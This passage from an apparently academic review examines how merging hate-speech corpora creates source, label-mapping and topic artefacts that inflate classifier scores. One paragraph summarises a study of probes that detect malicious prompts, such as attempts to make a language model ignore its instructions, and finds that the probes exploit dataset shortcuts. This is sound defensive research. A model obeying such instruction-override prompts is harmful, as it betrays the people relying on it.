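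MetaHate's baselines, such as BERT's macro-F1 of 0.80, are pooled scores, so they do not measure how much of the performance comes from recognising sources. The 0.71 from the Twitter set cannot be used to estimate that share, since MetaHate has a different mix of sources, but it shows that a pooled macro-F1 in the 0.70s does not prove that a classifier is detecting hate in the posts at all.

The link between a source corpus and a label also depends on how the merged corpus was compiled. In the unified Twitter set, 78% of Waseem and Hovy's tweets are hateful, because Antypas and Camacho-Collados left out tweets that another source already contained and could not recover others that had disappeared. In a copy that other researchers downloaded in late 2018, 32% were hateful. A tweet from this source is therefore probably labelled "hate" in one merged corpus and "not hate" in another. HateXplain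 is 31% hateful in the Twitter set but 59% hateful in the merger by Dang and colleagues, who count its offensive posts as hate.

Researchers in neighbouring fields use similar rules to check their benchmarks. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a widely used fake-news corpus with a classifier that sees only the metadata. It compares this audit to an older test for datasets in which a program must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models that saw only the second sentence did much better than chance on those datasets, because the people who wrote the sentences had left patterns in them. If a model does well without the information the task should require, the benchmark needs scrutiny before anyone trusts a good score on it.

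### Whether a classifier can infer the origin

The rule above uses the corpus name in each record, but a classifier has only the text, so a post's origin can help it only if that origin can be inferred from the text. Researchers can test this by training a second model to predict which dataset an item came from, though they have mostly done so outside hate-speech research.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) merged 18 datasets of prompts to language models, 105,000 prompts in all. He trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations to separate malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a model ignore its instructions, from ordinary ones. A similar classifier, trained to identify which dataset each prompt came from, was right for 96.6% of the prompts.

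Six of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only ordinary ones, so the dataset alone often determines the label. He measured the effect with AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation over the pooled data, but fell to 0.912 when he left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Across four language models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

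Fomin then looked for the features responsible by comparing each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when one dataset was left out of training. He counted a feature as a shortcut if leaving out a single dataset made its weight collapse or change sign. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Some only identified a dataset. For example, email formatting in his pool identified a collection of harmless Enron emails.

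Lost shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because a held-out dataset may also contain kinds of attack that no other dataset covers. Single-class datasets don't fully explain it either, since the gap was 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both classes. Merged hate-speech corpora are usually less extreme than Fomin's pool. In the unified Twitter set, only one of the 13 corpora has a single class, all the texts are tweets, and the compilers removed links and user mentions. Even so, some of its corpora are easy to recognise by subject, such as the one about East Asians and Covid-19. MetaHate draws on ten platforms, which gives a classifier more clues to a post's origin.

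The clearest measurements come from medicine, where the sources are hospitals instead of corpora. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Most of the pneumonia cases were from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy ones from the NIH, so in about 73% of pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, this ranking places the sick patient higher. Ranking the unified Twitter set by each corpus's share of hate would give an AUC of 0.81.

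Zech and colleagues then trained a neural network on the images from both hospitals.

| AUC for pneumonia, tested on | Trained on that hospital only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.733 |
| Both hospitals pooled | – | 0.931 |
| Indiana University, not used in training | 0.756 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (NIH) | 0.815 |

The joint network scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but within each hospital it did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone. Its apparent advantage came from comparing patients across hospitals. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images.

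The researchers also built training sets of 20,000 patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia, that differed only in how the cases were split between the two hospitals. A network trained on data in which one hospital had ten times the other's pneumonia rate scored higher on pooled test images than one trained on equal rates, but the gain did not carry over to the X-rays from Indiana. This is the strongest evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers changed the link between origin and label while keeping the overall rate of disease the same.

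Preprocessing every source the same way does not remove the signal. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026), a model identified which of three collections a breast X-ray came from almost perfectly (average AUC 0.9998), although all the images had been preprocessed the same way. Adding cancer cases from the other collections to the training data did not improve detection over using one collection alone.

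### When adding a source makes a classifier worse

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found that a shortcut can damage a classifier as well as inflate its test scores. They trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital, then added data from a second, and tested both versions on patients from both hospitals. They split the test patients into four groups, sick and healthy at each hospital, and recorded accuracy on the group where it was lowest.

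Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though the test also used data from that hospital. When images were dropped to keep the training set the same size, accuracy fell in 51% of settings. The harm tended to be greater when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one.

To check that the shortcut was responsible, Compton and colleagues split the patients by whether a rule based only on hospital would label them correctly. In 37 of the 47 settings that got worse, accuracy rose for the patients the rule labels correctly and fell for the others. Better use of the medical signs should not lower accuracy for either group, so this pattern suggests that the models were using the shortcut. In the unified Twitter set, the posts at risk of being misclassified this way would include the 105 harmless tweets in the East Asian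 corpus and the 351 hateful ones about the US election.

Pneumonia is harder to detect on an X-ray than an enlarged heart, and adding data from another hospital often made pneumonia detection worse but nearly always improved detection of enlarged hearts. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies more on the hospital when the signs of disease are hard to read. If that holds for text, origin should matter most for hateful posts without slurs, because their wording offers fewer clues to the label. However, X-rays from one machine share properties that no human reader would notice, and tweets may carry a weaker trace of their source, so the 43% found for X-rays is not an estimate for hate speech.

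### One author as a source

A dataset from a single platform can still contain a source artefact if a few people wrote most of its hateful posts. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) found this in the dataset by Waseem and Hovy. They recovered 14,949 of its tweets, written by 1,590 users, and 4,839 of these tweets were hateful. Eight users wrote all the racist tweets, and one of the eight wrote more than 90% of them. Another user wrote at least 40% of the sexist tweets. Together these two accounts produced 65% of the hateful tweets.

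Arango and colleagues calculate that a rule could reach an F1 of 87% by labelling one particular user's tweets racist, another's sexist and everyone else's harmless. Even without the account name, a classifier can learn a person's favourite phrases, targets and hashtags.

Arango and colleagues tested two neural-network classifiers from 2017 and 2018, whose developers had reported F1 scores of 93% and 94%. The scores fell to 73% and 80% after they fixed two leaks between the training and test data, one caused by duplicating hateful tweets before the split. When they then split the data so that no user appeared in both sets, macro-F1 dropped to 43.9% for the first classifier and 34.9% for the second, and F1 on hateful tweets dropped to 23.5% and 6.7%.

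The drop is real, but unfamiliar authors may not explain all of it. The share of hateful tweets also differed, from about 30% in training to roughly half in the test set, as the published precision and recall imply. On such a test set, a classifier that gave every tweet the same label would score about 33. The second classifier scored barely higher than that, and the first only somewhat higher.

Arango and colleagues then tried to repair the dataset. They kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class, which left 5,576 tweets, 1,490 of them hateful. To bring in more authors, they added the 1,430 hateful tweets from Davidson's data, but no harmless ones. The combined dataset had 7,006 tweets, 2,920 of them hateful. With no user in both the training and test sets, the two classifiers now reached a macro-F1 of 78.4 and 75.8.

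The repair removed much of one artefact but introduced another, because every tweet from Davidson's data now had the label "hateful". A rule that labels those tweets "hateful" and the rest "not hateful" would find 1,430 of the 2,920 hateful tweets with no false positives. Its F1 is 0.66 on hateful tweets and 0.85 on the others, for a macro-F1 of 0.75. Origin alone would therefore give scores nearly as high as the classifiers'. Keeping each user's tweets out of either the training or the test data does not prevent this, since many users can share a source.

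A cross-dataset test is more informative. Arango and colleagues trained the classifiers separately on the original and the repaired data, then tested each version on 9,000 tweets from HatEval, 42% of them hateful. The last column gives the scores for labelling every tweet hateful.

| On the HatEval tweets | First classifier, original → repaired | Second classifier, original → repaired | Always "hateful" |
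|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on hateful | 69.1 → 44.8 | 59.5 → 48.4 | 42.0 |
| Recall on hateful | 12.5 → 64.4 | 13.2 → 87.3 | 100 |
| F1 on hateful | 21.1 → 52.8 | 21.6 → 62.3 | 59.2 |
| Macro-F1 | 47.5 → 51.6 | 47.2 → 54.1 | 29.6 |
| Accuracy | 60.8 → 51.7 | 59.7 → 55.5 | 42.0 |

After the repair, F1 on hateful tweets rose from about 21 to 52.8 for the first classifier and 62.3 for the second, which Arango and colleagues present as a substantial improvement. But labelling every tweet hateful would score 59.2, which beats the first classifier and is only three points below the second. The main change was that the classifiers flagged more tweets. The first flagged about 60% of them, up from about 8%, and the tweets it flagged were then hardly more likely to be hateful than a tweet picked at random. Accuracy fell for both classifiers. Macro-F1 rose by four and seven points, which is better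 evidence that the repair did some good.

Arango and colleagues limited the tweets per user, added new authors and raised the hateful share of the training data from 32% to 42% all at once, so their experiment cannot show which change produced those gains. Adding Davidson's harmless tweets in proportion would have brought in new authors without tying his data to one label. The finding about the two prolific users does not depend on the changes to the training data, and it applies to any merged corpus that includes Waseem and Hovy's tweets.

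### Corpora collected in the same way

Compilers might try to avoid source artefacts by merging only corpora whose makers searched for posts in the same way. In 2019 Michael Wiegand and colleagues compared six abusive-language datasets and found that classifiers usually scored higher on datasets that began with a random sample of posts than on datasets gathered around chosen topics. But the datasets also came from different places, including Wikipedia, Twitter and Facebook, so the comparison could not separate the effect of the search method from that of the source.

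Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared two ways of sampling posts from the same source. They used 312,737 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and 1.8 million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform. From each collection they drew samples of 20,000 posts, some at random and some by searching for words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". They trained a support vector machine on each sample and averaged the results over three samples of each kind.

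| F1 on abusive posts | Random sample | Topic sample | Difference between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65.6 | 52.0 | 13.6 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 | 4.8 |
| Difference between sources | 31.9 | 23.1 | |

The source mattered much more than the search method. Topic sampling lowered the share of abusive posts from 9.5% to 6.2% on Wikipedia but raised it from 8.1% to 9.3% on Civil Comments. In their survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) also conclude from this study that the text source affects a dataset more than the sampling strategy.

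Vocabulary may account for part of the gap between the sources. In the random samples, 64% of the abusive Wikipedia posts contained a word from a list of abusive terms that three native speakers had checked, compared with 32% on Civil Comments. This makes abuse on Wikipedia easier to detect for a classifier that counts words and short phrases. Merging the two would therefore combine corpora that differ in vocabulary and difficulty, even though both were collected the same way.

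Part of the difference that Razo and Kübler attribute to the text source may come from how people labelled the text. They counted a Wikipedia comment as abusive if its annotators had marked it "toxic" or "severely toxic", and a Civil Comments post as abusive if its toxicity score was 0.5 or higher.

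## Different definitions turned into one label

Compilers who start from the same posts can end up with very different shares of hate because they map the labels differently. Annotators sorted the tweets that Thomas Davidson and colleagues published in 2017 into three categories, which researchers have since reduced to two in at least four ways. Depending on the rule, hate makes up from 6% to 83% of the tweets kept.

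### One dataset under four rules

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. They deliberately excluded much offensive language because they considered it different in kind from an attack on a group. Their examples were some African Americans' everyday use of a form of a racial slur, quoted rap lyrics, and teenagers' use of homophobic slurs while playing video games. They asked crowd workers to label each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither, and told them that a particular word, however offensive, does not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

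The public file has 24,783 tweets. *HateCheck* (2020), which presents test sentences for hate-speech classifiers, reports that 1,430 are hateful (5.8%), 19,190 are offensive (77.4%) and 4,163 are neither (16.8%). Anyone who wants two classes has to decide what to do with the offensive tweets.

| Rule for the offensive tweets | Hateful | Not hateful | Left out | Share hateful | F1 on hate from flagging every tweet |
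|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as hate | 20,620 | 4,163 | 0 | 83.2% | 0.91 |
| Count as not hate | 1,430 | 23,353 | 0 | 5.8% | 0.11 |
| Drop | 1,430 | 4,163 | 19,190 | 25.6% | 0.41 |
| Count as hate if at least one annotator chose hate, otherwise drop | 4,741 | 4,163 | 15,879 | 53.2% | 0.69 |

Zia and Malik (2026), in *An Explainable DistilBERT–BiLSTM–Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection*, and Dang and colleagues count the offensive tweets as hate. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) has nearly the same split, 83.3% to 16.7%, but its classes are "safe" and "unsafe", which suit offensive tweets better. *HateCheck* counts offensive tweets as not hate when training its classifiers. Antypas and Camacho-Collados drop them, as does *Hate Speech and Offensive Language Detection using an Emotion-aware Shared Encoder* (2023), whose hate corpus has 5,593 tweets,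 the combined total of the hateful tweets and those that are neither hateful nor offensive.

The rule in the last row uses the annotators' individual votes. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, call a tweet hateful if most annotators chose hate, or if most chose offensive and at least one chose hate. They exclude all other offensive tweets. They report that tweets of the second kind make up 69.8% of their hateful examples from this dataset. The counts in the table follow from the 8,904 tweets they kept. Subtracting the 4,163 that are neither hateful nor offensive leaves 4,741 hateful ones, and most annotators had marked 3,311 of those as offensive but not hate speech.

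The mapping also changes what a score means. Zia and Malik report an F1 of 96.78% for their two-class version. If that is F1 on the hate class, a program that labels every tweet as hate would score 90.8% on their version and 11% on the version used for HateCheck.

Each rule also affects what a classifier learns about swearing. Counting offensive tweets as hate overrules the annotators, most of whom had said these tweets were not hate speech. Dropping them leaves a dataset in which vulgar language occurs mostly in hateful tweets, so a classifier may learn to flag any swearing. Counting them as not hate keeps the annotators' distinction but makes the task hard. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on all three categories wrongly labelled only about 5% of the 19,190 offensive tweets as hate, but that is about 960 tweets, more than the roughly 870 hateful tweets it correctly identified.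 Its precision on hate was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, for an F1 of 0.51, although its overall F1 was 0.90.

### One tweet with two labels

Hugging Face's *hate speech offensive* is a copy of the dataset that includes the annotators' votes. One tweet replies to a post cheering the Cowboys, an American football team, by telling the author to shut up and adding a vulgar insult. One annotator called it hate speech and two called it offensive. The tweet is hateful under Dang and colleagues' mapping and harmless under the HateCheck mapping. Antypas and Camacho-Collados leave it out, and Shubeli and colleagues count it as hateful because of the one hate-speech vote.

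If a merged corpus contains two copies of the dataset with different mappings, one tweet can have both labels. If one copy counts offensive tweets as hate and the other counts them as not hate, the merged corpus has 49,566 rows, 44.5% of them labelled hateful, and 19,190 tweets appear once with each label. A classifier that uses only the text gives both copies of such a tweet the same label and gets one of them wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 61.3%.

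Removing duplicates does not show which label is correct. If the deduplication program keeps whichever copy it meets first, the order of the files determines the label of 19,190 tweets. If it discards every tweet with conflicting labels, 1,430 hateful and 4,163 harmless tweets remain, the same result as dropping the offensive tweets at the start.

MetaHate could contain such conflicts because it includes Davidson's tweets both directly and through the Curated Hate Speech Dataset. Piot and colleagues do not list the mapping they used for each source. Mody and colleagues write only that they extracted two classes, hateful and non-hateful, so it is unclear what they did with the offensive tweets.

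### What merged corpora count as hate

Piot and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of mixing. They included only datasets with a definition of hate speech similar to their own, and they state that they do not treat offensive content as hate speech. Later in the paper, however, they describe the collection as covering hate speech, toxic behaviour, cyberbullying, aggression and related concepts, and their list of sources fits this later description.

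| Source in MetaHate | Posts | What the annotators judged |
|---|---|---|
| Ex Machina | 115,705 | Whether a Wikipedia comment contains a personal attack |
| TRAC, 2018 and 2020 | 19,916 | How aggressive a post is, on three levels |
| Context Toxicity | 19,842 | Whether a Wikipedia comment is toxic |
| OLID | 14,052 | Whether a tweet is offensive |
| Toxic Spans | 10,621 | Which words make a comment toxic |
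| BullyDetect | 6,562 | Whether a Reddit post is cyberbullying |

These sources hold about 187,000 posts, or 11% of the entries before deduplication. None of them has a category for hate, so any of their posts that count as hate in MetaHate were originally labelled for something else. The Jigsaw comments do have an "identity hate" label, alongside five broader ones such as "toxic" and "obscene", but Piot and colleagues do not say which of the six they used.

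Piot and colleagues say they included OLID because its definition of offensive content resembled their definition of hate speech. But OLID's offensive class includes insults aimed at individuals, which it labels separately from those aimed at groups or other targets. Insults to individuals fall outside Piot and colleagues' definition, which requires an attack based on attributes such as race, religion, ethnicity or gender.

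Antypas and Camacho-Collados counted an offensive OLID tweet as hate only if it was aimed at a group, on the assumption that insults to groups very probably concern protected characteristics. The assumption fails for groups such as a party's voters, but the rule is narrower than counting all offence as hate. Under this rule, 1,142 OLID tweets count as hate, or 8% of those they kept, whereas about a third of OLID's tweets are offensive.

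Antypas and Camacho-Collados also state their other rules explicitly. If a source divided hate into kinds, such as racism and sexism, they counted all of them as hate. If a source separated hate from offensive or profane language, as Davidson's does, they counted only the hate class. For Measuring Hate Speech, which scores each post from annotators' answers to ten questions, they used the cut-offs set by its creators. Where they had the individual votes, they accepted any label that at least two annotators shared, even if those two were not a majority.

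These rules still produce a label artefact. The unified Twitter set keeps 13,689 of OLID's 14,100 tweets, so most of OLID's offensive tweets without a group target must be labelled "not hate". The set excludes all the offensive tweets in Davidson's data. Insults to individuals therefore serve as examples of "not hate" only when they come from OLID, although both datasets consist of tweets found by keyword.

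### A corpus with its class counts reversed

Compilers can also make mistakes when they describe the finished corpus. The abstract of the paper on the Curated Hate Speech Dataset and the repository page by Mody and colleagues both swap the class counts. The correct counts are 371,452 non-hateful sentences and 80,250 hateful ones. The hateful share of 17.8% points to the error, as does the body of the paper, which describes balancing the classes by dropping sentences from the larger, non-hateful class.

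Before using the main file, final_preprocessed_data_yidong_devansh.csv, a user should count the values in its label column. In the paper by Mody and colleagues, 1 means hateful and 0 means non-hateful, so about 80,250 rows should have a 1. The published counts of hateful and non-hateful sentences add up to 451,702, seven fewer than the paper's total of 451,709, so the user should also look for rows with missing or unexpected labels.

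Counting does not show whether 1 means hateful in every source, so the user should also read a few dozen sentences from each class. Davidson's file uses 0 for hate speech, 1 for offensive language and 2 for neither. A compiler who copied the first two codes unchanged would label his hateful tweets harmless and his offensive ones hateful. There is no sign that Mody and colleagues did this, but a user can check by looking up some of Davidson's tweets in the merged file, which would also show how they mapped his offensive class.

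### How annotators' votes become a label

Every mapping starts from labels that already combine several people's answers. At least three workers judged each of Davidson's tweets, and the researchers kept the majority's choice. The crowdsourcing company reported 92% agreement overall, but agreement varied by category. A majority chose hate speech for 5% of the tweets, and the workers were unanimous on only about a quarter of these, or 1.3% of all tweets. The majority and unanimous figures were 76% and 53% for offensive language and 16.6% and 11.8% for "neither", so workers were unanimous on about 70% of the tweets in each of these categories.

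High agreement can also result from hate being rare. For this reason, researchers often report Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the Gab Hate Corpus, Bäumler and colleagues list a kappa of 0.23 on whether a post is an assault on human dignity. They also list a variant called PABAK, which is twice the observed agreement minus 1 when there are two classes, as 0.67. The two values together imply that pairs of annotators agreed on about 83% of their judgements, when chance alone would have given about 79%. Annotators do better on some other datasets. ETHOS, a small set of YouTube and Reddit comments, has kappas between 0.84 and 0.98 for labels such as whether a comment concerns race or religion.

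When annotators disagree, the label depends on the rule for combining their votes. Suppose that 30% of people would call a certain tweet hate speech. If *n* independent annotators judge it and the rule requires at least *k* votes for hate, the chance that it ends up labelled as hate is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) × 0.3ʲ × 0.7ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* annotators out of *n*.

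| Votes needed for "hate" | Chance that the tweet becomes "hate" |
|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 66% |
| 2 of 5 | 47% |
| 2 of 3 (majority) | 22% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 16% |
| 3 of 3 | 3% |

Antypas and Camacho-Collados accept any label that two coders share. With three coders, this is the same as a majority vote, but with five, as in their sexism dataset, it can nearly triple the chance that a tweet counts as hate compared with a majority vote. They chose the rule because they expected it to produce more realistic data and more robust classifiers.

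One study can also apply different rules to different sources. In HateXplain, three annotators each labelled every post as hate, offensive or normal. Shubeli and colleagues drop the posts with an offensive majority, count those with a hate majority as hate, and count the rest as not hate. A HateXplain post with one vote for each category therefore counts as not hate, while a Davidson tweet with one vote for hate and two for offensive counts as hate.

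Researchers disagree about whether minority votes are errors. Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, defend majority voting because it limits the influence of outliers. Shubeli and colleagues cite research that found disagreement over abusive language can reflect legitimate differences in interpretation. Davidson's data contain examples of both error and interpretation. Some workers apparently labelled a tweet as hate because it contained a slur, although it criticised a football team for using that slur as its name. But the workers also tended to call racist and homophobic words hateful and sexist words only offensive, a consistent view that a majority vote turns into the label.

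Waseem and Hovy's dataset has a separate category for sexism, which compilers usually map to hate. A sexist tweet is therefore likely to be labelled hate if it comes from their dataset but offensive if it comes from Davidson's. The compiler's rule for offensive tweets then determines whether the two sources contradict each other in the merged corpus.

### Whether "hate" means the same thing in two datasets

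Datasets that share the label "hate speech" may define it differently. Moghaddam and colleagues compared the labels of 18 English datasets and found direct contradictions. In a large Twitter dataset by Cagri Toraman and colleagues, hate speech is only abuse that threatens or incites violence, while humiliation, discrimination and insults are "offensive language". In Measuring Hate Speech and two other datasets, all of these are hate speech. MetaHate includes both Toraman's dataset and Measuring Hate Speech, so unless its mapping counts offensive tweets as hate, a humiliating remark about a religious group will tend to have a different label depending on which of the two it came from.

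Fortuna, Soler and Wanner (2020) compared hate-speech datasets to find out what their categories cover. According to *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024), the 2020 study found that classifiers can perform differently even on datasets with very generic categories, because the definitions differ or annotators apply them inconsistently.

To test whether classifiers follow their own dataset's definition, Khurana and colleagues broke the definitions of six English datasets into parts, such as which groups can be targets, whether dominant groups count, and whether a post must incite violence, discrimination or hatred. The definitions conflict on some of these points. HateXplain counts attacks on men and white people as hate speech and Dynamic Hate does not, so a sentence like "white men are trash" is hateful under the first definition but not the second. Mapping labels cannot fix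 this, because both datasets call their category "hate".

They then trained models on each dataset and tested them on HateCheck's sentences, plus sentences they had added about men and white people and some that were offensive but not hateful. They expected about 80% accuracy or more on anything a definition covered, because the sentences are deliberately simple.

Most of the models fell short of the definitions behind their training data. Davidson's definition covers incitement to violence, expressions of hatred and insults to groups, but models trained on his data did well only on violence. Models trained on HateXplain missed most of the hateful sentences. Models trained on Dynamic Hate did best, but they labelled attacks on white people as hate, which their definition excludes. Accuracy rose on most points when Khurana and colleagues removed the offensive tweets from Davidson's data and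 two other datasets before training. Some of this gain is expected because a model that can answer "offensive" is at a disadvantage on a test that offers only "hate" and "not hate".

They also tested each model on the hateful posts of the other datasets. Models did not find more of the hate in datasets whose definitions resembled that of their training data. The Dynamic Hate model again did best, finding 90% of Davidson's hateful tweets and 95% of HateXplain's hateful posts, though a side experiment suggests that its training data's nearly equal class sizes partly explain this. The test counts only how many hateful posts a model finds, so a model that flags many posts tends to score well. Still, the result gives compilers reason for caution when they select sources by comparing written definitions, as Piot and colleagues did. A dataset's annotators may not have followed its definition, and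 its posts may not cover everything in that definition.

### Joining annotation schemes instead of collapsing them

A compiler can build a larger scheme with a place for each original label instead of reducing every scheme to two classes. Moghaddam and colleagues did this for their 18 datasets, using 17 dimensions in five categories, including the target, intensity, directness and theme of the abuse. They split compound labels into their parts and merged labels that had different names for the same thing, such as "target", "topic", "theme" and "domain". With such a scheme, a compiler could record a threat against a religious group separately from an insult to a single person and decide later whether each counts as hate.

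Fillies and Paschke (2025) trained a classifier on such a joint scheme in *Improving Hate Speech Classification with Cross-Taxonomy Dataset Integration*. They combined the hateful posts in Dynamic Hate, which have labels for 29 target groups and five types of hate, with 5,000 hateful statements labelled with ten target categories. The joint scheme is a tree, and each post gets a 1 for every level that applies to it. An attack on black people gets a 1 for "target of hate", "physical attributes", "skin colour", "people of colour" and "black". An attack on people of colour in general gets a 1 for the first four and a 0 for "black".

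A language model trained on Dynamic Hate was run on a second dataset to see where the two labelling schemes clashed. In the first version of the label tree, "people of colour" and "black" were separate branches. The model labelled 88% of the posts about people of colour as about black people, and its F1 on people of colour was 0.03. Moving "black" under "people of colour" and retraining the model raised that score to 0.94. "LGBT+" was harder to place. The tree classed it as a movement, but the model assigned 85% of those posts to sexuality, and the mismatch remained.

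The model's F1 on an independent set of YouTube comments rose from 0.73 to 0.84 after further training on the second dataset. About half of these comments are hateful, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of about 0.67 for the hate class. The gain is evidence that the combined data helped, but not that the joint scheme did, because Fillies and Paschke did not train a comparison model on the same data with a plain hate label. The design also has a source artefact, because they took only hateful posts from the two main datasets and all the harmless ones from Discord, a chat platform. A training post's source alone therefore predicts whether it is hateful. This makes the model's perfect F1 for "hate" on the second dataset weak evidence that it can detect hate, and the YouTube score is the better measure.

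### For and against a broad label

The main advantage of a single broad label is that a compiler can use nearly every source, including those with only two classes, and so get enough examples to train on. When Antypas and Camacho-Collados kept the original kinds of hate, they had 44 categories, one with only four tweets, and had to group them into six to get a usable set. A broad label also suits a moderation system that only needs to select posts for human review. Piot and colleagues consider missing a hateful post worse than flagging a harmless one, and on that view the hate class can acceptably include some posts that are offensive but not hateful.

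Davidson and colleagues object that a classifier trained this way wrongly labels many people as hate speakers and fails to distinguish commonplace swearing from serious attacks. Such errors can have legal as well as social consequences, since hate speech is a crime in some countries. Moghaddam and colleagues point out that Canada's Criminal Code covers it. Dang and colleagues, who use a broad label themselves, warn that it may inflate recall on datasets whose original category was already broad.

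How much the mapping matters depends on what the classifier is for. If it only selects posts for people to read, a broad label takes up more of reviewers' time. If researchers use it to estimate how common hate speech is, the mapping can determine the estimate, since the same 24,783 tweets are 5.8% hateful under one rule and 83.2% under another. Compilers can let users choose their own mapping by publishing each post's original category and vote counts next to the binary label. Davidson's file has both, so anyone can recompute all four versions in the table above. MetaHate has only the text and a 0 or 1, so its users cannot apply a different mapping.

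## Topics and words that stand in for hate

The search method used to collect posts for annotation determines which subjects a corpus covers. The resulting topic artefacts can exist within a single source corpus or arise only from merging several corpora.

### How collectors find hateful posts

Founta and colleagues estimated in 2018 that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so collectors rarely rely on random sampling alone. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, distinguish two alternatives.

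In focused sampling, the collector decides in advance which terms, topics or communities to search. Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for 17 terms, and another dataset comes from Facebook pages chosen for their contentious subjects. One source in Piot and colleagues' MetaHate consists of nearly 40,000 Reddit posts found with just three slurs.

In boosted random sampling, the collector starts with a random sample and adds posts likely to be abusive. Founta and colleagues added tweets with a negative tone and at least one word from a list of offensive terms. Besides its random sample, a large Wikipedia dataset also includes comments by users whom the site had blocked for personal attacks.

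Other corpora, such as the Gab Hate Corpus and the Stormfront dataset, are random samples from a single community. The choice of community still shapes the vocabulary. *Features or Spurious Artifacts?* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2022) found that the words most associated with hate were mainly about race on Stormfront and religion on Gab.

### How merging alone can tie a word to hate

Researchers often measure the association between a word and a class with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than chance predicts:

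PMI(word, hate) = log₂ [ P(word and hate) / (P(word) × P(hate)) ] = log₂ [ P(hate | word) / P(hate) ]

PMI is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A PMI of 0 means the word gives no information about the class, and a PMI of 1 means posts with the word are twice as likely to be hateful as posts in general.

Suppose corpus A has 1,000 posts, 80% of them hateful, and a word such as "immigrants" occurs in 20% of both the hateful and the harmless posts. Corpus B also has 1,000 posts, but only 10% are hateful, and the word occurs in 1% of both the hateful and the harmless posts.

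| | Posts | Hateful | Posts with the word | Hateful posts with the word | Share hateful among posts with the word | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 160 | 80% | 0 |
| Corpus B | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| Merged | 2,000 | 900 | 210 | 161 | 77% | 0.77 bits |

Within each corpus, posts containing the word "immigrants" are no more or less likely to be hateful than other posts. In the merged corpus, 77% of the posts with the word are hateful, against 45% of all posts. The arithmetic is the same as for the user-name placeholder in the discussion of source artefacts, but the problem is harder to fix because "immigrants" is part of a post's meaning, whereas a corpus compiler can delete a placeholder without loss.

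Merging can also weaken the association between a word and hate. Suppose 90 of the 100 posts containing "football" in one corpus are hateful. Adding a random sample with 900 such posts, nine of them hateful, lowers the share from 90% to about 10%. The result depends on which corpus supplies most of the posts containing the word.

### Football as a sign of abuse

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer compared six datasets to see how sampling affects classifiers, reducing the labels in each to abusive and not abusive. They counted the abusive posts that contained a word from a list of abusive terms and called this abuse explicit. They then trained FastText, a simple and fast text classifier, on each dataset and tested it by ten-fold cross-validation and on the other five datasets. The last column averages the five scores from the other datasets.

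| Dataset | Posts | Abusive | Explicit share of abuse | Macro-F1, same dataset | Average macro-F1, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boosted random sampling* | | | | | |
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | 312,737 | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta (Twitter) | 59,357 | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | 1,525 | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| *Focused sampling* | | | | | |
| Warner (mixed sources) | 3,438 | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
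| Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) | 16,165 | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 15,000 | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

Abuse without abusive words should be harder to detect, and within-dataset scores mostly fall as the share of explicit abuse falls. The exception is Waseem and Hovy's dataset, where fewer than half of the abusive tweets contain an abusive word but the classifier still scored 80.5.

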